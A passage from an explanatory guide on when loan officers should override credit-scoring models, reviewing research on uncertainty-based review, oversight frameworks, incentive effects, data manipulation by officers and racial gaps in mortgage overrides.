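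Every lender should also have officers review a small random sample of cases from outside the band, to check the selection rule. If officers read 200 random refusals with PDs above 15.3% and find eight with documented grounds for approval, the band is missing about 4% of the refusals in that range, and the lender should look at what the eight have in common.

### Sending uncertain cases to people can backfire

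Some systems use the model's uncertainty to choose which cases a person may override, since a person might do better where the model is weak. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that this approach can harm the groups it should protect.

One paper compares two designs for handling uncertain predictions. In selective abstention, the system hides an uncertain prediction and the officer decides without it. In selective friction, the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain.

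Their case against abstention starts from Blattner and Nelson's finding that thin and noisy credit files are more common among poorer and minority applicants. If the model is less certain about these people, a neutral rule sends more of them to manual review. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy applicants can therefore go through different processes because one belongs to a group with less data. Abstention also wastes information, because an uncertain prediction can still help an officer reach a more accurate decision.

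Friction avoids the separate process, but an officer may treat the flag as a warning about the applicant and refuse someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues consider this the most troubling outcome, because prejudice could easily be the real reason for the refusal. They are also sceptical that officers will approve applicants the model wrongly refused. To support this, they cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which they describe as evidence on lenders. That study is about judges' bail decisions, so it supports a claim about loan officers only indirectly.

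They think neither design is likely to be direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because uncertainty is too loosely connected to race or sex. Indirect discrimination, which is assessed in three steps, is a more serious risk for abstention.

1. The uncertainty threshold is a criterion that the lender applies to everyone.
2. It puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage if members of that group more often end up in the slower and less consistent process.
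3. The lender can still justify it as a proportionate way to reduce wrong decisions, but must consider less discriminatory alternatives. These include recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, and using friction.

Abstention is hard to defend when those alternatives exist. Friction is easier to justify because everyone goes through the same process and the officer can still see the prediction. Friction could still be unlawful if the flags led officers to refuse more people from a protected group.

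Under UK data protection law, an applicant loses the safeguards for automated decisions once an officer is meaningfully involved. This gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer, but the reviewer's biases may increase the lender's liability under the Equality Act. Private lenders, unlike UK public bodies, have no duty to investigate possible discrimination in advance, so it may go unnoticed until someone sues.

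The legal argument seems sound, and it probably also applies to an ordinary PD band if the band sends more of one group to a slower process. The measure of uncertainty is less convincing for lending. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is highest at a probability of 50%. That works for their hypothetical model, where the more likely outcome determines the decision. But in the running example, an applicant with a PD of 50% has an expected loss of 2,200 and is an easy refusal, despite having the highest entropy. Entropy is also the same for two applicants with a PD of 14%, even if one has a thin file and the other has twenty years of records. A lender could instead look for weak predictions by training the model on several random samples of its past loans and checking how much each applicant's PD changes.

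A review gives a second chance to an applicant the model would refuse, but it can only delay or take away a loan the model would approve. A lender could therefore send uncertain refusals to an officer and let uncertain approvals through unless there is a specific warning sign, accepting some extra defaults. The lender should still show the officer the PD, perhaps after the officer has recorded a first opinion.

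### Review before the decision or monitoring afterwards

For files that nobody reads in advance, a lender can still have staff watch the system and intervene. The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026, Bulletin 2026-54, distinguishes these two kinds of control. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, human-in-the-loop here generally means approval before the bank uses an output or action, and human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by people with both the authority and the practical ability to step in. ("Super intelligence" is simply the federal government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.)

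The choice between reviewing decisions before they take effect and monitoring them afterwards can depend on the consequences of a mistake, how much the system does by itself, the volume of work, and whether the lender can undo the action. A lender can reverse a refusal the next morning, but it can't easily recover 10,000 that it has paid out. This favours review before large approvals and monitoring for small refusals. A reversal may still come too late for an applicant who needs the money by Friday, so monitoring is suitable only if someone responds quickly when a refused applicant objects.

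Monitoring is an effective control only if the person doing it can act in time. If the system decides 500 applications an hour and an analyst checks the figures each evening, a fault that starts at 9 a.m. can affect 4,000 applicants by 5 p.m. The lender needs an alarm that goes off when, for example, the approval rate moves by ten percentage points within an hour. It also needs a named person who can pause the system without asking for permission.

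OCC (2026) sets the level of control by what could go wrong, not by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a simple scorecard that rejects loan applications automatically may need closer oversight than a language model that summarises files for an officer. But the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and a footnote points to the April guidance on model risk for other models.

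The framework also doesn't require a bank to have either kind of human control. It is a resource for examiners and sets no enforceable standards. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank would still be sensible to read it, since its examiner may ask questions from it.

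### Authority limits, second signatures and written reasons

The 1997 guidance called for clear rules on who may override a score and when. The lender in the running example might use the following rules (the limits are invented).

| Override | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Approve a loan of up to 10,000 with a PD of up to 15% | One credit officer |
| Approve a larger loan, or one with a PD of 15% to 20% | The officer and a senior officer outside the sales team |
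| Approve a loan with a PD above 20% | The head of credit |
| Refuse an applicant the model would approve | Two credit officers, whatever the size of the loan |

Every row needs someone who can approve the loan. If the lender banned all approvals above 20%, an applicant in the EU or the UK who exercised the right to human intervention would get a reviewer with no power to change the result. The limits should also cover brokers. Dan Immergluck, a fair-lending researcher who contributed to the San Francisco Fed's collection, warned that a lender could leave discriminatory overrides to its brokers and report few or none of its own.

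A second signature is most useful on refusals, because those mistakes stay hidden. If it costs another 40, a low-side override has to bring the PD down to 9.3% instead of 10% to cover the cost of the reviews. The second signature adds little if the second officer sees only the first officer's conclusion. At least in a random sample of cases, the second officer should read the documents and form a view before seeing the first officer's reasons.

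The written reason should name the new fact, the document that proves it and why the model didn't use it. In the running example, an officer could write: "Card balance paid in full from savings on 3 May, statement attached. Bureau figure dates from 20 April." A colleague can check that and apply the same standard to the next applicant, but couldn't check "Good customer, low risk." Sargeant and colleagues also propose that officers give reasons when they agree with the model, and that the system log its uncertainty and whether it showed a flag. They think required reasons are probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, but note that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

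The OCC also told banks to set maximum override rates. It defines the low-side override rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off who are approved. If 4,000 of 10,000 applicants fall below the cut-off and officers approve 120 of them, the rate is 3%, whereas it would be 1.2% as a share of all applications. A lender should treat the maximum as a signal to investigate, not as a quota. If the limit is 120 overrides a month and the 121st applicant has a bank statement proving that the bureau is wrong, the officer should approve the loan and the lender should find out why there are so many such cases.

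## Weigh the evidence on whether overrides improve decisions

Rules about who may override a model are worth having only if officers' overrides lead to better decisions than the model would have made alone. A lender could test this cleanly by letting a random half of a few thousand overrides take effect, following the model on the other half, and comparing profits a year or two later. None of the researchers below ran that experiment. Some compared people with a model, some gave people a score they hadn't had before, and others gave people more freedom to depart from a score. Much of the apparent disagreement among their results comes from treating these as the same test.

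### More freedom to depart from a score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods now and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment all subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line if they had private information about the customer. None of the suppliers knew about the experiment.

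The slider mattered because most suppliers used Credit2B's report as part of the paperwork for an approval. Moving the slider changed the report, so an employee could depart from the model and still have a report that matched the decision in the file. The gap between what suppliers lent and what the model recommended grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending didn't change, but the slider group made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

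Over the next two months, the slider group had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the control group, and it sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The improvement was concentrated among private firms with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when dealing with public companies or with private firms that were on social media.

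This looks like an effect of soft information, meaning facts that someone learns by talking to or knowing the borrower and that the model doesn't have. A model can gather what a visible firm publishes about itself, so a person adds most when a firm publishes little. The suppliers' notes are consistent with this. In the slider group, employees had commented during the past year on 18% of the customers whose credit departed most from the model, and on 6% of the others. Comments on the platform include information that a credit bureau would be unlikely to have on file, such as a rumour that a customer had lost its largest client, and an email from a customer who was out of cash but promised to pay because the supplier had been generous from the start.

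Such customers were a minority, though, as firms without social media received only about 11% of the loans to private firms in the main analysis. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider seems to have made late payment worse, but that estimate is only marginally significant. Sales orders rose faster in the slider group, so some suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Unlike a bank that earns only interest, a supplier can recover the cost of a late payment through its margin on the goods.

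Two months is also a short time, and "late" here means that a payment slipped into the category of 1 to 30 days overdue, far short of the 90 days that usually count as default. Nor did the control group simply obey the model. Before the experiment, the amounts that both groups lent already differed from the recommended lines by about 50% on average. Costello and colleagues therefore measured the value of more discretion over some discretion, and they had to infer the use of the slider from the lending because Credit2B didn't save the adjustments. (Costello sat on the company's advisory board, as the paper discloses.)

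### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the credit decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have made them with the AI's advice since then. The company gave two reasons for bringing officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and competition was pushing it towards businesses for which soft information probably mattered more.

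Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the third arrangement in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

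The sample has 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them, so most were low-side overrides. On average, the officers lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at a lower rate and for eight months longer.

Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. Actual profit averaged 13,153 yuan a loan and the estimate averaged 12,109 yuan, so the officers appear to have added 1,044 yuan a loan, or about 9%. The average gain was 0.209% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.16%. On a loan of 10,000 yuan, those figures equal about 21 yuan and 616 yuan. Actual profit was lower than the estimate on 43% of the loans.

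The average is small and the variation around it is large, so it matters more which overrides add value. The table shows, in percentage points of the amount lent, how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with a given feature and other loans.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
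| Officer wrote an unusually long comment | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Loan approved in the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Loan approved just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote province | −0.60 |
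| Officer was behind on the number of approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The factors with positive effects are all soft information. One officer wrote that the borrower expected a legal dispute to end within a month or two, after which cash would start coming in. The AI's data included the lawsuit but probably not the borrower's expectation. Still, the harm from a personal tie was about twice the benefit of knowing that the family would help. Officers from the borrower's province may have known more about the borrower, but any benefit from this was smaller than the harm from being lenient.

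Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results in busy hours and around holidays to mental fatigue, which seems plausible. Their evidence for algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a model even when it performs better, is weaker. They infer aversion when an officer adjusts the AI's terms for a borrower who has other loans, reasoning that the AI should be better at such complicated cases. Officers did do worse on these cases, but they may have just found them difficult. The other sign of aversion is a request for documents the AI had already processed. An officer who asks for a bank statement to check whether the model has the right card balance would count as averse, even though a careful reviewer should make that check. The effect of these requests was no longer significant once the analysis included all twelve features.

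Those features, along with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. A lender could ban decisions around holidays and between people from the same province and still not know which of the remaining overrides to trust.

### What the profit estimate assumes

The average gain depends heavily on how much the borrower would have drawn under the AI's terms. The company approves a credit line, and the borrower decides how much to draw. In an example from the paper, the AI recommended a line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have drawn half as much from a line half the size, which puts the AI's profit at 3,491 and the officer's gain at 2,442.

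But the AI's line was large enough for everything this borrower drew, so whether the officer gained or lost money depends on how much the borrower would have drawn at the AI's higher rate. If the borrower had drawn the same 100,000, the profit would have been twice 3,491, or 6,982, and the officer would have cost the company 1,049.

To support their assumption, Chen and colleagues show that borrowers drew about 0.90 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit. This could also be because officers give larger lines to people who need more money. As a check, they reran the analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the AI's limit. Personal ties, remote areas and pressure to catch up still reduced the officers' contribution, but most of the soft-information effects lost significance. They don't report the average gain under this assumption.

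They also assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms. Those loans would have been smaller, which makes them easier to repay, but with higher rates and shorter terms, which make them harder to repay, so defaults could have risen or fallen. As a check, they dropped the 16% of loans on which a borrower had been at least ten days late. Most of the patterns remained, but the assumption matters most for the loans they dropped.

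The study's method of comparison causes more trouble where the AI recommended refusal. Suppose an officer lends 200,000 to someone the AI would have refused, and the company loses 60,000. Following the AI would have avoided the whole loss. But the study assumes the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount, say 100,000, to somebody else who repaid principal in the same pattern. It therefore counts a loss of roughly 30,000 against the AI, which halves the apparent cost of the officer's mistake. For these loans, 61% of the total, the study tests whether the officer chose a better amount, rate and term, but hardly tests whether the officer was right to approve the loan at all.

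The sample contains only approved loans because, under Chinese privacy law, the company may not keep data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the result, since the company told them that officers rarely reject anyone the AI approves, and when both reject an applicant there is no difference to measure. Even if they are right, the study has no data on high-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant the AI approved.

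Defaults with a real loss of principal were too rare to analyse. The company pursues late payers hard, contacting their relatives and business associates if necessary, and China has no personal bankruptcy, so it usually gets its principal back. Lending more is a fairly safe way to raise profits under those conditions, but it would be much less safe for the lender in the running example, which loses 5,000 of every 10,000 when a borrower defaults.

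### Where models beat people

Other studies compare a model deciding alone with a person deciding alone. Liu (2022) compared loan officers with a machine-learning model at another small-business lender in China, and the model performed better. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper, the officers used fewer of the recorded facts, tended to combine them in a simple additive way, and gave too much weight to whatever stood out. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that automated underwriting also outperformed human underwriters on car loans. The human underwriters had more trouble with complex cases and underpriced loans to win customers.

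The pricing result has little to do with underwriters' intelligence, since an underwriter may know that a rate is too low and still offer it because losing a customer looks worse than earning a thin margin.

These studies are strong evidence against returning to decisions by officers alone. They are weaker evidence against overrides, since an officer who starts from the model's PD doesn't have to process all the hard information again and can concentrate on whatever is missing. But Liu's officers struggled with large amounts of hard information, Jansen and colleagues' underwriters struggled with complex files, and the Chinese officers who had the AI's advice did worst with borrowers who owed money elsewhere. These results suggest that officers should hesitate to override the model when their only argument is a different reading of the same debts and incomes, because the model is probably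 right.

### How loans approved against the model turn out

Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011) studied German savings banks, where overrides made up more than 16% of acceptances. Costello and colleagues report that Puri et al. found loans approved through discretion later performed no differently from the others.

Equal default rates could be an impressive result. Suppose the loans a model approves default at 4%, and officers override it to approve applicants whose predicted probability of default averages 14%. If that second group also defaults at 4%, the officers have picked out the good borrowers remarkably well. The result would be far less impressive if the overrides were all just below the cut-off, or if the scores didn't predict much for those applicants. The comparison also can't show how many of the applicants who stayed refused would have repaid, because lenders only observe repayment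 on loans they make (the "selective labels" problem).

A randomised trial at a bank in Africa gives less favourable evidence. *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen, 2017) covers 28 branches that made small-business loans averaging about $600 at more than 60% interest a year. In half of them, officers continued to visit each business, draw up simple accounts with the owner and take the case to a committee. From May to August 2015, the other half used a score based on credit bureau data. The system recommended approving about 65% of applications and refusing 15%, and it sent the remaining 20% through the old procedure. Staff could override its recommendations with management's approval.

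Staff in the scoring branches approved 63% of the people the system recommended refusing. These loans were about five percentage points more likely to run over 30 days late than loans the system had recommended. Many of the overrides were sensible corrections, because the system listed old debts as unpaid when the officer could confirm that the customer had repaid them. In other cases, officers told interviewers that they didn't trust the computer. Their pay also depended partly on loan volume, and they worried about losing income.

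Gietzen also calculated what the system would have recommended in the branches that didn't use it. Staff there approved 89% of the applicants it would have refused, without seeing its recommendation, and 27.3% of those borrowers paid late. In the branches that used the system, staff approved only 63% of the applicants it recommended refusing, and 27.1% of those borrowers paid late. If staff had used the recommendation to turn down the riskiest of these applicants, the ones they approved should have paid late noticeably less often.

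By that estimate, the scoring branches refused about 440 extra people from this group who were no riskier than those they approved, and about 320 of them would never have been 30 days late. The officers often overrode the system, but except when correcting its data, they don't seem to have been good at judging when to do so.

Across all applications, refusals rose by six percentage points in the scoring branches. When the other branches adopted the system in September, their refusals jumped too, so the system was almost certainly the cause. Gietzen found no significant change in late payment, but the estimated rate was 3.2 points higher in the scoring branches. With only 28 branches, the data are compatible with anything from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher, so the result isn't good evidence that the score was as accurate as the officers.

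Scoring was cheaper, though. Gietzen cautiously assumes that it cut operating costs by 10% and left late payment unchanged. Under the middle of three assumptions about profit, the bank gains about $11 on a $600 loan. If late payment really rose by 3.2 percentage points and each extra late borrower cost the bank half the loan, the gain would be only about $2.

### A score can help before anyone reads it

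People may also decide better because a score exists, even if they never follow it. For *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A committee discussed each application for about five minutes. Its members were the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two colleagues. They could approve or reject the loan, pass it to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

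The researchers randomly divided 1,421 applications into three groups. The committee got no score for the first group, as before. For the second, it got a score at the start, calculated from facts already in the application. For the third, it had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees settled 89% of applications themselves without a score, and 4.6 percentage points more with one. With a score, they also spent longer on the difficult cases and sent fewer to the regional manager, whose time is expensive. About 9% of borrowers in all three groups were in default after a year.

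In the group that saw the score late, committees settled 5.2 percentage points more of their applications than usual, and 3.9 points of that increase came in the provisional decisions, before anyone had read the score. That is about 75% of the effect, though this share is rough because the two figures are not statistically distinguishable. The committee had no new facts at that stage, but the officer knew that colleagues were about to see an independent estimate of the applicant's risk. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly made officers share more clearly what they already knew.

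BancaMia had no automatic decision to override, so the trial can't show whether people improve on a model. But it does make experiments like *The Power of Disagreement*, which asked people for a first opinion and then showed them the model's answer, harder to interpret. People who know the model's answer is coming may give a better first opinion than people who have no model, in which case these experiments would understate the benefit of people and models working together.

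### Why the results differ

Setting the comparisons side by side removes much of the conflict.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu; Jansen and colleagues | People alone with a model alone | The model did better |
| Gietzen | People alone with a model that people can override | More refusals, no clear change in late payment, lower costs |
| Paravisini and Schoar | People alone with people who get a score | More decisions, no clear change in defaults |
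| Costello and colleagues | Some discretion over a model with more discretion | Fewer late payments, mainly among firms with little public information |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers with a model's advice and an estimate for the model alone | A small average gain that depends on the assumptions |
| Puri and colleagues | Loans approved through discretion with other approved loans | No difference in performance |

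A model can beat people who work alone, and people can still improve on that model when they know something it doesn't. Only Chen and colleagues measure how much people improve on the model, and their counterfactual is estimated. *The Power of Disagreement* provides more direct evidence that the combination can work, since evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone.

The rest of the variation probably has several causes, starting with how much people could learn about the borrower. A supplier deals with its customers all the time, and the Chinese officers spent half an hour with each applicant. In both studies the benefit was larger where there was more soft information or less public data. But the African bank's officers visited businesses in person and their overrides still showed little skill in picking the better risks, so access to the borrower isn't enough.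 Perhaps what they learned on a visit didn't predict repayment, or they overrode the system for other reasons.

Those other reasons may well include incentives, since the car-loan underwriters wanted to win customers and the African officers wanted to protect their volume. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number they approved. The harm from sharing a province with the borrower fell from 1.57 percentage points to 0.31, and the benefit of noting family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79. But the harm from deciding in the busiest hours rose from nothing to 0.60 points. The new rule applied to all officers from the same day, so other events in 2024 could explain part of these changes. Experiments that vary officers' pay give better evidence.

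Whether a review pays for itself also depends on the size of the loan. If a review gained 0.209% of the loan, as at the Chinese lender, and cost the same 40 as before, it would pay for itself only on loans of more than about 19,000. That threshold should be lower for the lender in the running example, because a lender that reviews only borderline cases should gain more per file than one that reviews everyone. Similarly, in Gietzen's calculation, scoring saved the African bank money on small loans, but on its few very large ones the bank would have done better to pay for the full visit, because each good borrower it refused cost it much more.

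The model's quality also changes, even when nobody alters it, so an override policy that loses money can become harmless within months. Late in 2015 the African bank moved towards larger and longer loans, but its score had been built for very small ones. The gap in late payment between loans approved against the system's advice and loans it had recommended shrank from 5.4 points to 1.8, which was no longer statistically significant. Officers may have become more selective, since they overrode the system less often by then, but the system may also have become worse at predicting risk.

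### Loans the studies don't cover

None of these studies tests overrides of instant consumer credit decisions, like the one in the running example. In those decisions, no employee has met the applicant and the loan is small, so the conditions under which people added most in the trade-credit and small-business studies are missing. Overrides may still help, because an applicant can send in a bank statement that the model never saw. But the results for the Chinese officers and the American-style slider don't show that a lender's consumer reviewers improve decisions, because the people in those studies had far more information.

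These studies provide no good evidence on whether high-side overrides improve decisions for any type of loan. In the African bank's scoring branches, staff refused 488 applicants whom the system recommended approving, about 5% of those it recommended, and nobody can tell how many of the 488 would have defaulted.

The researchers also studied cases that the lender chose to show its staff, whereas applicants who exercise a legal right to human review put themselves forward. Reviewers might do much better with these applicants' cases than with ordinary files, or they might mostly hear from people desperate for money. None of the studies separates such requests from the rest.

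## Guard against bad incentives, discrimination and automatic agreement

An officer with the right information can still decide badly because a bonus depends on approving the loan, because the officer discriminates by race or sex, or because agreeing with the model is less work than overriding it. A lender can look for signs of all three problems in its own records.

### Paying officers for volume

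A large US bank came closer to a proper test in 2005 than the Chinese lender, which changed the incentives of all its officers at once. The US bank's small-business loan officers in New England had always earned a fixed salary. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied what happened when the bank moved about half of them to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast the officer decided.

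The bank chose the officers who were on one of two personnel computer systems left over from earlier mergers. The choice wasn't random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, so the comparison is fairly good. It covers more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

The bank hoped that officers would find new customers, but they didn't, and the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Instead, officers approved more of the applications they already had. In the 2017 version of the paper, the number of loans rose by 31%, the average loan grew by 15% and the default rate rose by 24%. Officers on the bonus scheme approved a larger loan than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for other officers.

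Nobody could have predicted the extra defaults from the files, because the approved applicants had much the same credit scores, internal risk ratings and interest rates as before. But external credit scores now counted nearly twice as much in the decision to approve, while the officer's own risk rating, which drew on a long interview with the applicant, no longer had a detectable effect. Agarwal and Ben-David couldn't observe the soft information, but they infer that officers were ignoring it when it was bad and approving loans that looked good on paper. That inference fits the pattern well.

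The averages understate the default rate on the extra loans. In the raw figures, 4.2% of ordinary loans and 5.2% of loans under the bonus scheme were at least 90 days late within a year. If 1,000 loans with 42 defaults became 1,310 loans with 68, the extra 310 loans had 26 defaults, or 8.4%. This is probably a little too high, because some of the extra defaults came from making loans larger. The lender in the running example could accept 8.4%, since it breaks even at 10.7%. A bank that earns a thin margin on business loans of several hundred thousand dollars probably couldn't.

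As a safeguard, the scheme withheld an officer's bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of that officer's approvals unsatisfactory. This didn't prevent the rise in defaults, perhaps because the paperwork was fine. A lender would do better to watch for approvals that rise while applications don't, loans larger than the customer requested, and credit scores that stop predicting default. At this bank, the scores still predicted default for loans of the usual size but not for unusually large ones.

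The simplest remedy is a fixed salary, which the bank brought back in 2006. A lender that wants to keep a bonus could hold part of it back for a year and reduce it if the loans default. But it shouldn't base the bonus on defaults alone, because an officer could then protect the bonus by refusing every applicant who looks doubtful.

### Re-entering the data until the applicant passes

Removing loan officers' power to override a model doesn't necessarily stop them from influencing its decisions. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a European bank whose computer rated each applicant for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 and refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they entered the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts, and they could change those figures and ask for a new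 rating. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether the borrowers repaid.

On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan. After the first refusal, the officer raised the customer's monthly income on the application from €1,900 to €1,950 and changed the customer's debts.

| Attempt | Debts entered | Result |
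|---|---|---|
| 1 | €23,000 | Rating of 12, refused |
| 2 | €10,000 | Rating of 11, can be approved |
| 3 | €19,000 | Worse than 11, refused |
| 4 | €10,000 | Loan made |

The third attempt gives the officer away. Someone who believed that the debts were €10,000 would have had no reason to try €19,000.

Across 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010, officers asked for an average of 1.83 ratings per application. The number of ratings jumped for applicants who had just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, without lowering anyone's sales targets, the jump moved to 11.

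Honest officers might also check a file more carefully after a refusal, so the jump alone doesn't prove manipulation. The defaults are better evidence, because if the changes had been corrections, these loans should have performed about as well as similar ones. But an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 10% to 15% higher. Defaults were also more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession, which leaves little time to obtain a new document.

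A lender can't simply ban second attempts, because the reviewer had to correct an input and run the model again for the applicant with the paid-off card. That correction was legitimate because a bank statement supported it. The system should therefore require a document for every changed figure and keep a record of every attempt. The European bank's official records kept only the last attempt, and Berg and colleagues found the others in a risk system that hardly anyone used. If a change moves an applicant across the cut-off, a second employee should check the document before the lender pays out the money.

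The European bank checked a random sample of documents afterwards, but random checks are a weak deterrent. If a bank checks 2% of its loans and an officer manipulates ten a year, the chance of checking at least one of the ten is about 18%. Concentrating the checks on loans that passed only on a later attempt would be more efficient.

### Overrides and race in US mortgages

Most US mortgage lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure most of the country's mortgages. The system recommends whether to approve the loan, and doesn't use the applicant's race or neighbourhood to do so. An underwriter at the lender then decides, and can reject the recommendation.

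This makes it possible to compare people's decisions with those of a race-blind model on a large scale. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) did so in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, using nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The table shows how much higher the refusal rates were for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants, in percentage points.

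| Comparison | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Applicants with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| The same recommendation, lender, credit score, debts, income and so on | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The gap for Asian applicants in the last comparison was 1.4 points. These remaining gaps came from overrides. Lenders were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the system had recommended, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it hadn't.

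This pattern is consistent with discrimination but doesn't prove it. Underwriters know things that are missing from the data, such as how much cash an applicant has. The automated systems also use some of these facts, and they recommended Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than White applicants who looked identical in the data. There was almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so the missing facts are a weaker explanation for them.

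Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strict they were with White applicants. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. In a smaller set of lenders, the stricter ones had fewer late payments. They conclude that tough but race-neutral standards explain at least part of the gaps. That seems right, although strict lenders also make more discretionary refusals, which gives their underwriters more opportunities to discriminate. A similar study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points, so the gap has shrunk a great deal.

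Removing the underwriter may not reduce discrimination much. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises an earlier study in which lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But Bhutta and colleagues point out that the same team's published rejection estimates don't take credit scores into account. They found that the gaps in their own data were, if anything, larger at online lenders.

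Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to an incomplete application or to something they couldn't verify. An officer who phones one applicant about a missing payslip but lets another's file lapse has treated them differently, even though both files may look proper. So a lender should compare overrides by group, and also how often its staff ask each group for missing documents and how long they wait for them.

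### Professionals overseeing a biased system

People don't reliably correct a biased model either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and hiring professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In the banking version, the applicants were members of the public who had received 100 units of play money, seen it grow to 300 and decided how much to give back. The professionals' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants returned.

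The researchers assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group had no AI, and another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, as professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

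Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet even this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias, so a lender can't assume that sceptical staff will protect it from a discriminatory model.

Choosing between two strangers in a game is very different from reading a credit file, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But a lender should repeat its group tests of the model on the final decisions, after staff have made their changes. It should also tell staff when to override. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for better guidance on this and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

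### The Earnest settlement

Human discretion can also enter a model through its training data. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups and had trained them on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

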